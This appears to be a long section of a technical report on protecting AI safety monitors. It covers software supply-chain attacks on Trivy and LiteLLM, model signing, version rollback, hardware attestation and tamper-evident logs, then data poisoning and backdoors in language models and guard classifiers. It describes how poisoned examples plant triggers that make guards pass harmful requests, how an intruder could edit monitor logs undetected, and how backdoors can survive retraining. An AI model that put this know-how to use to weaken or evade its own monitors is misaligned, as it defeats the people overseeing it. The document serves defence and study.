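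A team can replace its credentials promptly only if it knows that it used the compromised tool. A component inventory, or software bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of the packages in each build. With one, a team can find out in seconds instead of hours whether an attack affects it, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. By 20 March, the day after the attack on Trivy, the Apache Software Foundation had established that a small number of its open-source projects used trivy-action (*Trivy Security Incident*, 2026).

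Many inventories list only what goes into the finished product. Such a list for LiteLLM would have left out Trivy, which ran during the build and never reached users. This kind of inventory would also have been little help to FutureSearch, because LiteLLM arrived there through an editor plug-in on an engineer's computer. A monitor's inventory should therefore cover build tools and developers' machines, along with the guard model, the libraries that load it and any outside blocklists.

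Teams also need to hear about the attack in time. The US National Vulnerability Database published its entry on the Trivy compromise at 22:16 UTC on 23 March, more than four days after the attack began. A team that relied on automatic matches against this database would have had about 12 hours before the first malicious LiteLLM release. Following the maintainers' announcements would have given the team several days.

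### Fixing dependencies to an exact hash

A version label on GitHub points to a particular state of the code, and someone with enough access can move it, as the attackers did with trivy-action's labels. Pinning a dependency means specifying it by its cryptographic hash instead, so that the pipeline either gets exactly that code or stops with an error.

Pinning trivy-action by hash protected most users who did it, but not those who had pinned a version from before 9 April 2025. Those versions fetched setup-trivy by its movable label, so a clean copy of trivy-action could still download a malicious copy of setup-trivy. Pinning therefore has to cover each dependency's own dependencies.

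GitHub also offers "immutable" releases, which are supposed to prevent later changes. The maintainers' advisory credited this feature with protecting the one trivy-action label that the attackers left alone, but Aqua's report suggested that they skipped it because it already pointed to the code on which they had based their malicious versions. Aqua also found GitHub's "Immutable" badge next to labels that the attackers had redirected, and advised users not to rely on it.

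For Python packages, developers can pin with a lock file, which records the version and hash of every package that an application needs. A lock file from the day before the LiteLLM attack would have kept installing the older, clean version. Lock files would not have protected developers who created or updated them while the malicious files were available, because, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook pointed out, those files were genuine uploads to PyPI with correct hashes. LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the attack because its developers had pinned its dependencies. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest.

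### Isolated builds and short-lived credentials

LiteLLM could have protected its publishing credentials from the malicious Trivy by running the scan on a separate machine that did not hold them. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff announced separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. With this separation, a malicious scanner could still copy the source code or report a false result, but it could no longer publish a release.

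Aqua's commercial product offers some evidence that isolation helps. Aqua builds it on separate systems that share no credentials with the open-source project, and reviews each new version of Trivy before adopting it. Aqua found no sign that the malicious code had reached this product. This is the company's own finding, although an outside firm, Sygnia, assisted with the investigation.

Short-lived credentials would have helped at the next step. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system lets a project register the pipeline that may publish its packages. When that pipeline runs, the build platform confirms the pipeline's identity to PyPI, which issues a token that soon expires. The attackers probably held LiteLLM's permanent credential for more than a day before using it, and a short-lived token would have expired by then.

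### How the attackers succeeded again in October

LiteLLM's developers adopted many of these measures. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, they introduced Trusted Publishers and signed images, and restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026, and it was downloaded about 49,000 times.

The developers traced this attack to a key that someone had put in a public repository in May. The team had noticed the mistake and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, the attackers used it to reach an internal system, where they found an access token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. They used that token to obtain the tokens of two engineers.

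In the week of the attack, the developers had relaxed the laptop rule so that any engineer could trigger a release and any other could approve it. The attackers triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other. The system checked only for two accounts, so the release passed without a second person looking at the change.

Isolation and short-lived credentials make a stolen publishing key less useful, but they can't protect users from someone who has taken over the release process. Here, the attackers controlled the pipeline that was entitled to request the short-lived credentials. That pipeline also signed the malicious release, so a valid signature offered users no protection. Users who had pinned an older version by hash were still safe.

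### Waiting before installing a new release

Users who pin their dependencies still have to update them eventually, and they can lower the risk by waiting before they install a new release. PyPI gives the example of refusing any package less than three days old. Even a one-day wait would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI quarantined within about three hours in March and two in October. Waiting would probably not have helped against the redirected trivy-action labels, because those labels were old and the attackers had copied the original dates.

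Willison (2026), who considers waiting the best current defence, noted that it relies on somebody else spotting the attack. In March, the early warning came when an engineer's computer crashed, which would not have happened so soon if all users had waited three days. But researchers can examine a release without installing it. Desimone, of the security company Elastic, built a program that compares new releases of popular packages with the previous versions and asks a language model whether the changes look malicious. Within days, it flagged a malicious release of Axios, one of the most widely used JavaScript packages. It had raised no false alarms by then, although Desimone warned that the sample was small and that he had developed the model's instructions on a single earlier attack.

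The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the library that reads incoming prompts, a three-day wait leaves the monitor vulnerable for three more days. PyPI acknowledges this and recommends that developers also scan for vulnerabilities, so that they can install urgent fixes without waiting. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, don't apply the waiting period to security updates by default.

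Such an exception needs limits, because attackers can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. An operator can require a published security advisory that names the fixed version, and can pin that version by its hash. Engineers should then compare the new release with the old one and try it on a machine with no real credentials. This process takes hours rather than days, and is worth doing when an outsider could reach the flaw by sending a prompt. If the flaw is in a feature the monitor does not use, the fix can go through the normal waiting period.

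## Signing model files: how to check that the approved guard model is the one running

A guard model is a folder of files, whereas pinning a package by its hash protects one file published by someone else. In a large organisation, one team trains the model, another tests it and a third loads it on hundreds of machines. Between teams, the folder may pass through a storage service, a model hub and several automated scripts. Each machine needs a way to confirm that the folder still matches what the testers approved.

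The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a method called model signing for checking that the approved model is the one running. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. It recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later use. Two months later, OpenSSF turned the signature format into a specification, which is described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

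### From a folder of files to one signature

With the default settings, the procedure has five steps:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so that a single signature covers all the files.
4. It records the signing event in a public log, which accepts new entries but no edits or deletions.
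5. Before loading the model, a machine checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Signing normally requires a secret key, which a thief can steal, as happened with LiteLLM's permanent publishing credential. The software can use such keys, but by default it uses Sigstore, a set of services that lets developers sign without keeping a secret key. An engineer or an automated pipeline proves its identity through a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues that identity a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

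Anyone with a Google account can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so the machine must also check that the signature belongs to the expected signer. For example, IBM's *Signature verification* instructs users of the company's Granite models to require one particular IBM address.

The public log helps a company catch misuse of its signing identity. If an insider signs a doctored guard model in the company's name, the log will contain an entry the company did not expect. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity.

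### One edited threshold

Suppose the team signs a guard model's three files, and someone then raises the blocking threshold for violent content from 0.5 to 0.9. The hashes below are invented and show only the first four of 64 characters.

| File | Contents | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | 8c1f | 8c1f |
| Tokenizer | Rules for splitting text into numbered pieces | 27d4 | 27d4 |
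| Thresholds | The score at which the monitor blocks each category | e90b | 41a7 |

The loading program finds that the third pair differs and refuses to load the model. The person who made the edit could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match the manifest. They could also delete the signature, so the program has to treat a missing signature as a failure.

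If the team had signed only the weights, the check would have passed. The guard model would still give a violent request a score of, say, 0.7, but the monitor would now let it through. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that organisations commonly sign only some of a model's files, leaving templates and settings open to alteration.

Signing the thresholds together with the weights means every change to a threshold needs a new signature. For a safety monitor this is mostly an advantage, because the signing step is a convenient place to require a second person's approval. The approval requirement works only if the live monitor reads its thresholds from the signed file.

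The verification software can also be faulty. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 fixed a bug that made the command-line tool report success even when verification failed. A script that relied on the tool's result would have loaded an altered model. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files not listed in the manifest, which is convenient when there is a stray text file in the folder but risky if the guard model's software reads any settings file it finds there.

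Operators can detect such faults by keeping a copy of the guard model with one byte changed and trying to load that copy after every update to the verification software. If it loads, the check is broken.

### Refusing to load an unverified model

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM, by contrast, calls its signing of Granite models experimental. OpenSSF describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. The signing package was still labelled "Alpha" in version 1.1.1, from October 2025.

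Signatures help only if someone checks them, and checking is less advanced than signing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, observes that users still have to check downloaded models by hand. Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, which starts and restarts programs across a group of machines. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on that verifies the model before a program starts and blocks the program if verification fails. The add-on was at an early stage when Sigstore presented it, and it acts only on programs that carry a certain label. If an engineer forgets the label, the model goes unverified, so the add-on does not meet Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked.

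Kliukovkin proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. The component that downloads a model would also verify it, so no label would be necessary. In strict mode, any error, including a missing signature or a crash of the verifier, would prevent the model from starting. An attacker who controls the storage could therefore stop new copies of the model from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. The design was still under community review when the paper appeared in July 2026.

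Hashing large files can slow down the start of a service. Kliukovkin measured the delay with 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. A plain download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as they arrived added less than 0.1%, but hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. With 14 gigabytes, closer to the size of a typical guard model, the separate pass added only 13 seconds. These figures don't include the time to check the signature itself.

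Someone can still change the files after the check, for example through a second program with access to the same storage. If the model's software crashes and restarts by itself, Kubernetes does not repeat the check. Kliukovkin's design makes the files read-only for the program that runs the model, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

### When the running file is not the signed file

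Operators often quantize a model before running it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. This creates a new file with a different hash, so the signature on the original weights no longer applies. In principle, a user could repeat the quantization and check that it produces an identical file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to do this. This is partly because the file format has no field for the software environment that produced the file.

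It is still possible to reproduce a quantized file exactly. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main quantized files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit.

The person who quantized a model could sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai point out that the signature shows only who made the file, not that it is a faithful copy of the original. For a safety monitor, it is probably most practical to quantize the guard model in-house, run the tests on the quantized version and sign that one. The tests then apply to the file that will run, and nobody has to trust a third party's conversion.

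### Records of how a model was made

A valid signature does not prove that a guard model works well or that its training data were clean. Google (2025) says that users can rely on a signed model only if nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained it.

Provenance records supply some of the missing evidence. in-toto is a format for signed statements, each of which identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a record of a build should contain and grades how hard the record is to forge. Build level 1 only requires that a record exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record. At level 3, the service also keeps the signing key away from the individual build steps, so a malicious scanner inside the pipeline, like the altered Trivy, could not forge a record.

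For a guard model, the record would list the hashes of the training data, the base model and the training code. If engineers later found that someone had planted examples in one dataset, they could look up which versions of the guard used it instead of suspecting all of them. The record would not have helped them detect the planted examples in the first place. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) also found that the field lacked efficient ways to tie evidence about training data to the finished model.

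An organisation can also issue test results as signed statements. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the model-signing project's page, ralphbean notes that model signatures, SLSA records and component inventories can all use the in-toto format. The program that loads the model could therefore require several statements about the same file, such as a build record from the training pipeline and a test report from the test team. in-toto's *Metadata Model* describes software that can also require signatures from a minimum number of different keys, so that the training team cannot release a guard model alone.

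These records would not have stopped the second LiteLLM attack, because LiteLLM's own pipeline built the malicious version, and a build record naming that pipeline would have been accurate.

### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 7 of a guard model misses a new kind of jailbreak and version 8 fixes this. An attacker who controls the storage can give a restarting machine version 7, whose signature is still valid. Kliukovkin's design can require a particular version if the signature includes one, but it does not specify how a machine would learn which version is the newest.

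The Update Framework (TUF) is an older design for software updates that deals with this problem. It divides the authority to publish an update among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | Where the keys usually are |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many of them must sign | Offline, with several people |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the released files | Offline, with the release team |
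| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | On a server |
| Timestamp | A pointer to the latest snapshot, with an early expiry date | On a server that signs automatically |

A machine first checks the timestamp and rejects it if it has expired. It then fetches the snapshot and the targets list, and rejects either one if its version number is lower than that of the last copy it accepted. An attacker who offers version 7 of the guard has to offer the old lists with it, and the machine rejects those because their version numbers are too low.

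The attacker could instead withhold the new lists, so that the machine gets no notice of version 8. This works only until the timestamp expires, so if the timestamp is valid for one day, the machine can raise an alarm within a day. It should probably keep running its current guard model in the meantime, because the signing server may just have crashed, and stopping every monitor over a small fault would cause a large outage.

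Splitting the roles limits the damage from a stolen key. The timestamp key is the most exposed because it sits on a server that signs every day. A thief who takes it can hide updates for longer but cannot release a malicious guard model, because that requires the targets keys.

Requiring several keys for a role makes theft harder still. Suppose each of five people has a 2% chance of losing a key to a thief in a given year. If any one key is enough to publish, the chance that a thief can publish is nearly 10%. If three keys are needed, it falls to about 1 in 13,000. This assumes the thefts are independent, which they often aren't. The LiteLLM attackers, for example, used an owner's token to get the tokens of two engineers.

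TUF rejects versions older than the last one a machine accepted, but Kubernetes often starts a guard model on a fresh machine that has no record of that version. Unless the operator stores the version number elsewhere, only the expiry date protects the machine from accepting an old model. TUF's check can also prevent a legitimate rollback. If version 8 turns out to block harmless requests, the release team should republish the version 7 files under a new, higher list number so that machines will accept them.

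### Proof from the hardware that a guard ran

All these checks run on the machine that loads the guard model, so a customer or remote auditor must trust the operator's claim that the machine ran them. Attestation gives outsiders evidence from the hardware.

The check relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change what runs there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the procedure. The hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the initial code and settings. An outsider who wants to verify the software sends a random number, and the processor signs a report that contains both the number and the measurement. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's key and compares the measurement with that of the approved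 software. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old report.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to guards for AI agents. It is meant for users who cannot tell whether a stranger's agent has the guard that its developer advertises. A public program containing the guard code runs in the protected environment, and every message to and from the agent passes through it. The signed report includes the program's measurement and a hash of the user's request and the reply. The user can therefore confirm that the reply came through this guard program, while the developer keeps the agent's instructions secret.

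The team tested the system on Amazon's cloud with an agent called OpenClaw. In simulated attacks, they altered the guard's code 10 times, the report 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the verification detected every change. They also measured the cost:

| Measure | Ordinary machine | Protected environment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms |
| Writing a reply, in the same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms |
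| Fact check with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms |
| Producing the signed report | None | 98 ms |
| Rent per hour | $0.0104 | $0.192 |

Across the tests, the protected environment slowed the guards and the agent by 25% to 38%. Most people chatting with an agent would tolerate that. Renting the machine costs 18.5 times as much, mainly because the protected environment needs much more memory. The baseline was a very small, cheap machine, so the ratio would presumably be lower for an operator who already rents large ones.

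In the experiment, Llama Guard 3, the model that classified the messages, ran outside the protected environment. The guard program called it through an outside company's service, so the signed report proved that the program had requested a verdict, but not which weights had produced it. To verify the weights, the operator would have to run the model inside the protected environment too, with a program that checks the signed manifest as it loads the files. Guard models usually run on graphics processors, which would need the same kind of protection, and the measured overheads do not include that protection.

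Jin and colleagues also warn developers not to advertise proof that a guard ran as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and proving that it ran would not have improved that figure. Since the guard's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can also study it for weaknesses. An agent that can run commands inside the protected environment may be able to bypass the guard, so the researchers suggest that developers supply only text instructions, not code.

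Jin and colleagues compare their system with attestable audits, a 2025 design by Schnabl and others that proves the model a user is talking to has passed certain tests. Such a proof is closer to what a monitor's operator wants to know, but the operator must rerun the full audit whenever the model changes.

Attestation also requires trusting the company that makes the hardware or runs the cloud. Jin and colleagues trusted Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. *Crossroads* (2026) uses protected environments only as an optional extra layer, citing recent attacks on them, some of which allowed attackers to forge reports. For a safety monitor, too, it seems wise to keep the ordinary signature and version checks and treat attestation as additional evidence.

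### Logs that reveal edits

After an incident, investigators need to know which guard model was running and what it reported. Someone who has tampered with the monitor has a reason to edit that record. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, recommends protecting such evidence with append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and a hash chain.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the software computes the entry's own hash from its text and that earlier hash together. A short log might look like this, again with invented hashes:

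| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Guard model version 8 loaded | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | 09:14 Alert: agent tried to edit the threshold file | 3f9a | b07c |
| 3 | 09:20 Engineer on call closed the alert | b07c | 51e2 |

Suppose an intruder changes entry 2 to "09:14 No alerts". Its hash becomes, say, d6c8, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b07c, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. An intruder who can write to the whole log can hide the break by putting d6c8 into entry 3 and updating that entry's hash to, say, e215. The chain is then consistent, and only someone who had noted the original final hash, 51e2, could prove that the log had changed. The intruder could also delete entries 2 and 3, which would leave a short but valid chain.

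The monitor has to send copies of its log to a machine outside the system it watches, under an account that neither the monitor's administrators nor the watched agents can use to edit or delete anything. A copy of the latest hash is enough to expose tampering, but investigators need the full entries to learn what happened. If the monitor sends copies once an hour, an intruder has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed.

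Sigstore's public log faces a similar problem, because whoever runs it could in theory show different versions to different people. One remedy is to have outside witnesses confirm that entries have only been added to the log, never changed or removed. When Sigstore presented Rekor v2, a redesigned log, it listed witnessing as a planned feature. Rekor v2 has since become generally available.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the monitor never logged. If an intruder switches off logging before changing a threshold, the chain ends there but remains valid. If the monitor also writes regular status reports to this log, investigators can see when the reports stopped.

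## Poisoned training data: Gmail's spam filter and the 250-document experiment

Gmail's spam filter learns from users' reports that a message in their spam folder is not spam. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping to make the filter more lenient. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not say whether any of them worked.

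This is data poisoning, an attack through the training examples. The spammers did not have to break into Google. If they had succeeded, Google would have trained, approved and distributed the weakened filter with valid hashes and signatures.

False reports can also make a filter too strict. Bursztein cites users of the forum 4chan, who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking. If a guard model learns from complaints, a similar campaign could teach it to block harmless requests.

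When poisoning makes a filter more lenient in general, users notice the extra spam. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is present.

### How 250 documents affected models of four sizes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest experiment so far on poisoning during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They followed a common rule for efficient training and used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest models were trained on about 260 billion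 tokens.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. This behaviour is fairly harmless, and the researchers could measure it with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training, while text without the trigger stayed normal. The attack failed with 100 documents.

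### Why a fixed count matters more than a percentage

The 13-billion-weight models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-weight ones, but the extra text did not weaken the poison's effect. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest.

Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. One person could write 250 documents, but hardly 155,000. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share, collecting more data doesn't make developers safer, and each new source gives an attacker another way in.

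Developers usually make a guard model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues tested this stage as well, on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, about the size of a typical guard. Their backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They raised the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and needed almost the same number of poisoned ones. The formula they fitted to the results was

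success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit about as well, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

The study's largest models are much smaller than today's leading ones, and Anthropic says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails after pretraining.

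The backdoors may also not survive later training. In one test, Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then removed nearly all of the effect with brief corrective training. But the corrective examples dealt with exactly that behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would find it harder to choose such examples.

### Experiments on guard models

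Souly and colleagues did not test guard models, though their fine-tuning results make it plausible that a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough to poison one. Other researchers have poisoned guard models directly, but they measured the poison as a percentage of the data.

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined a method called Rapid Response, which they say Anthropic uses in its safeguards. When a jailbreak gets past the guard, a second model writes variations of it, and the developer retrains the guard on them. The researchers retrained Llama Guard 4 on 6,000 examples and found that poisoning 1% of them could make the guard miss up to 96% of harmful inputs when a trigger was present. The simulated attackers could not change any labels or harmless examples, so a developer who protects only those would still be vulnerable.

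In other runs, the poisoned guard blocked harmless requests, including 98% of questions about professional law. This can weaken protection, because an operator who gets many false alarms may raise the blocking threshold and let more harmful requests through.

One percent of 6,000 examples is only 60, which fits the idea that a small number of poisoned examples is enough. But these results don't show whether 60 would be enough among 600,000.

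In an earlier experiment, Tong, Wang and colleagues (*BadJudge*, 2025) poisoned 10% of the training data for models that detect toxic text, and the models then passed 89% of toxic prompts as harmless. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the field, gives the figure as 83.9%. Either failure rate would make a guard useless, but someone who controls a tenth of its training data already has something close to an insider's access.

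Examining a finished model may not reveal a backdoor. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, some of which classified messages as safe or unsafe. The backdoors mostly left the models' scores on ordinary tasks about the same, and no search method reliably found every backdoor. The most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate triggers and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, and a developer could not be sure of doing that.

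They also found that some backdoored models had become easy to jailbreak in general. A developer can test for this weakness without knowing the trigger, although finding it doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model.

### Who can write to a guard model's training data

Anthropic argues that the number of documents was never an attacker's main problem. The harder part is getting any particular document into the training data at all. For a guard model, this depends on who can write to each of its sources:

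| Source | What it contributes | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Definitions of what the guard should block | Policy staff and anyone else who can edit the file |
| Synthetic examples | Text that another model generates from the policy or from known jailbreaks | Engineers, the generating model's supplier and, indirectly, users whose jailbreaks the model imitates |
| Human labels | Decisions about whether each example is allowed | Employees and outside contractors |
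| User reports | Complaints about content that the guard missed or wrongly blocked | Anyone with an account |
| Logged traffic | Real prompts, replies and actions | Every user, and the foundation model itself |

The table includes the foundation model because its replies and actions go into the logs. If developers train the next guard on those logs, the model helps shape its own monitor. An agent that reads web pages can also bring strangers' text into the logs.

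Few people can edit the written policy, but if a developer generates 50,000 examples from it, one altered definition could put the wrong label on thousands of them. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends treating the training data, the labelling process and the grading instructions as critical to security. The policy file should therefore have named owners and two-person approval, like the threshold file.

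Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied this less than the poisoning of public web pages. Labellers also have biases and make mistakes even without an attacker. Having two people from different contractors label the same example makes it harder for one dishonest labeller to change the result.

User reports are the most exposed source of training data. Bursztein advises against linking reports directly to penalties, and the same principle can apply to training. When a user reports that a message was harmless, a labeller should decide how to label it.

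Most guard models are built on a foundation model, so its training data affects them too. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on such risks, *AI Data Security* (May 2025). The agencies advise organisations to ask a foundation model's developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. This is useful, but it covers only compromised data that the developer has found.

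### What a hash can show about a dataset

The agencies recommend many of the same tools for data that developers use for model files. They advise organisations to hash their datasets, sign the original version and keep an append-only record of changes. Whoever makes a later revision should sign it. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should stop the run and look for changes. Developers can also follow this advice by keeping dataset snapshots, which are frozen copies with known hashes.

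Suppose a team takes a snapshot of its training data and computes the hash on 1 March, then starts training on 10 March. If an intruder changes a label in the snapshot on 5 March, the hashes no longer match and training stops. But the check detects only changes made after 1 March. It misses a spammer's false report that entered the dataset on 20 February, because the team computed the hash from data that already included the report.

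Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the curator has checked it. If the curator publishes a hash for each item, users can detect and discard any item that has changed.

Hashes don't protect against bad edits that are already on Wikipedia when someone copies the site. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way before editors corrected the pages. They recommend copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough to review them before releasing the copy.

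A guard model's developers could adopt a similar delay by holding new user reports for, say, two weeks before training on them. This would give the developers time to notice a sudden flood of reports. To avoid delaying protection against new jailbreaks, they could exempt examples that their own staff have written or checked.

### Source records and limits on contributors

A source record lists where each training example came from, when it arrived, which account supplied it and who labelled it. If an account later turns out to belong to an attacker, the developers can use the record to find and remove everything that account supplied. The provenance formats used for model files can store much of this information.

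For synthetic examples, the record should also identify the text the generating model worked from. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, each original jailbreak yielded about three training examples on average. If the record listed only the generating model, the developers could delete a malicious original but leave its variations in the dataset.

Source records don't show whether a contributor is honest, because an attacker may use a new account with no history of abuse or steal a trusted one.

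Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to users who send many reports. Suppose 2,000 honest users send two reports each and one spammer sends 6,000. The spammer supplies 60% of the reports, but a limit of ten per account would reduce that share to about 0.25%.

Limiting how many examples each account can contribute works well when an attacker has to outnumber honest users, as the Gmail spammers presumably did. It is less effective against a backdoor, which may need only a small number of examples. With a limit of ten, 25 accounts can supply 250. Bursztein also notes that such limits have created a busy black market in accounts. Developers can make the limit harder to get around by applying it to groups of accounts that seem related, such as those that share a payment method, and by counting contributions over the whole life of the dataset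 instead of starting again each month.

### Duplicates, outliers and spot checks

The joint guidance recommends removing duplicates and near-duplicates, and searching for examples that differ sharply from the rest. A program can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near-copies by comparing their wording. These comparisons should catch an attacker who sends the same report hundreds of times, but may miss one who rewrites each report. A much stricter check could also delete the deliberate variations that Rapid Response depends on.

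Outlier checks have a similar problem. Souly and colleagues mention that ordinary data contain many anomalies, so these checks can raise false alarms. This is probably worse for a guard model, because it needs to learn from jailbreaks, and many of them are strange text.

People can also read a random sample of the data, but a fixed number of poisoned examples is harder to find in a larger dataset. If 10,000 examples include 250 poisoned ones, a sample of 200 has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one. If a million examples include 250 poisoned ones, the chance is about 5%, and a reviewer would need to read about 18,000 examples to raise it to 99%. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poisoned example.

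Records of where each example came from help reviewers narrow the search. Suppose only 20,000 of the million examples came from sources that outsiders could write to, and that these include all the poisoned ones. A sample of 200 from those sources has about a 92% chance of including a poisoned example. It therefore makes sense for reviewers to spend most of their time on user reports and logged traffic, although this would miss poison added by an employee.

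### Testing the guard after retraining

Bursztein suggests comparing a newly trained classifier with the previous one on the same traffic. In shadow mode, the new guard judges live requests, but the old guard still decides which ones to block. If the two disagree on 6,000 of a million requests, reviewers can look for a pattern in those 6,000, such as the new guard passing one kind of fraudulent message that the old guard blocked. The comparison would probably miss a change that an attacker introduced in small steps over several updates, since each new guard would differ only slightly from the last.

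A protected test set helps reveal gradual changes because it stays the same from one update to the next. Bursztein calls it a "golden dataset", a collection of known attacks and normal content that a classifier must judge accurately before release. People who supply or label training data should not be able to write to the test set, and no example should appear in both sets. If user reports fed both, the same false label could enter each, and the guard would score well for repeating the error.

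Developers also need to separate the results by topic. Suppose law questions made up 1% of the harmless test cases for the guard that blocked 98% of them. The overall false positive rate would rise by only about one percentage point, which the developers might dismiss as normal variation.

Neither test is likely to reveal a backdoor, because the trigger will probably not appear in the test set or in ordinary traffic. Souly and colleagues ran standard tests on one of their backdoored models and found no significant difference from the clean version. A good score on a protected test set is therefore useful evidence against the kind of poisoning Gmail faced, but weak evidence against a backdoor.

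The agencies suggest that an abrupt change in a model's performance is more likely to come from an attack, and a gradual one from normal changes in its inputs. This may help an operator decide what to investigate first, but a patient attacker can make the change gradual.

### Retraining from a clean snapshot

Deleting poisoned examples from a dataset has no effect on a guard that has already learned from them. The most dependable repair is to restore a snapshot of the dataset from before the poison arrived and train a new guard on it, starting from the original foundation model. The developers can then check the later data and add it back one source at a time.

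Continuing to train the poisoned guard on clean data would be cheaper, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In one of the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor learned at the start had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. Tong and colleagues reduced their backdoor's success rate to nearly zero by merging the weights of several models into one. But *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived later safety training. If the developers don't know the trigger, they can't confirm that a repair has worked.

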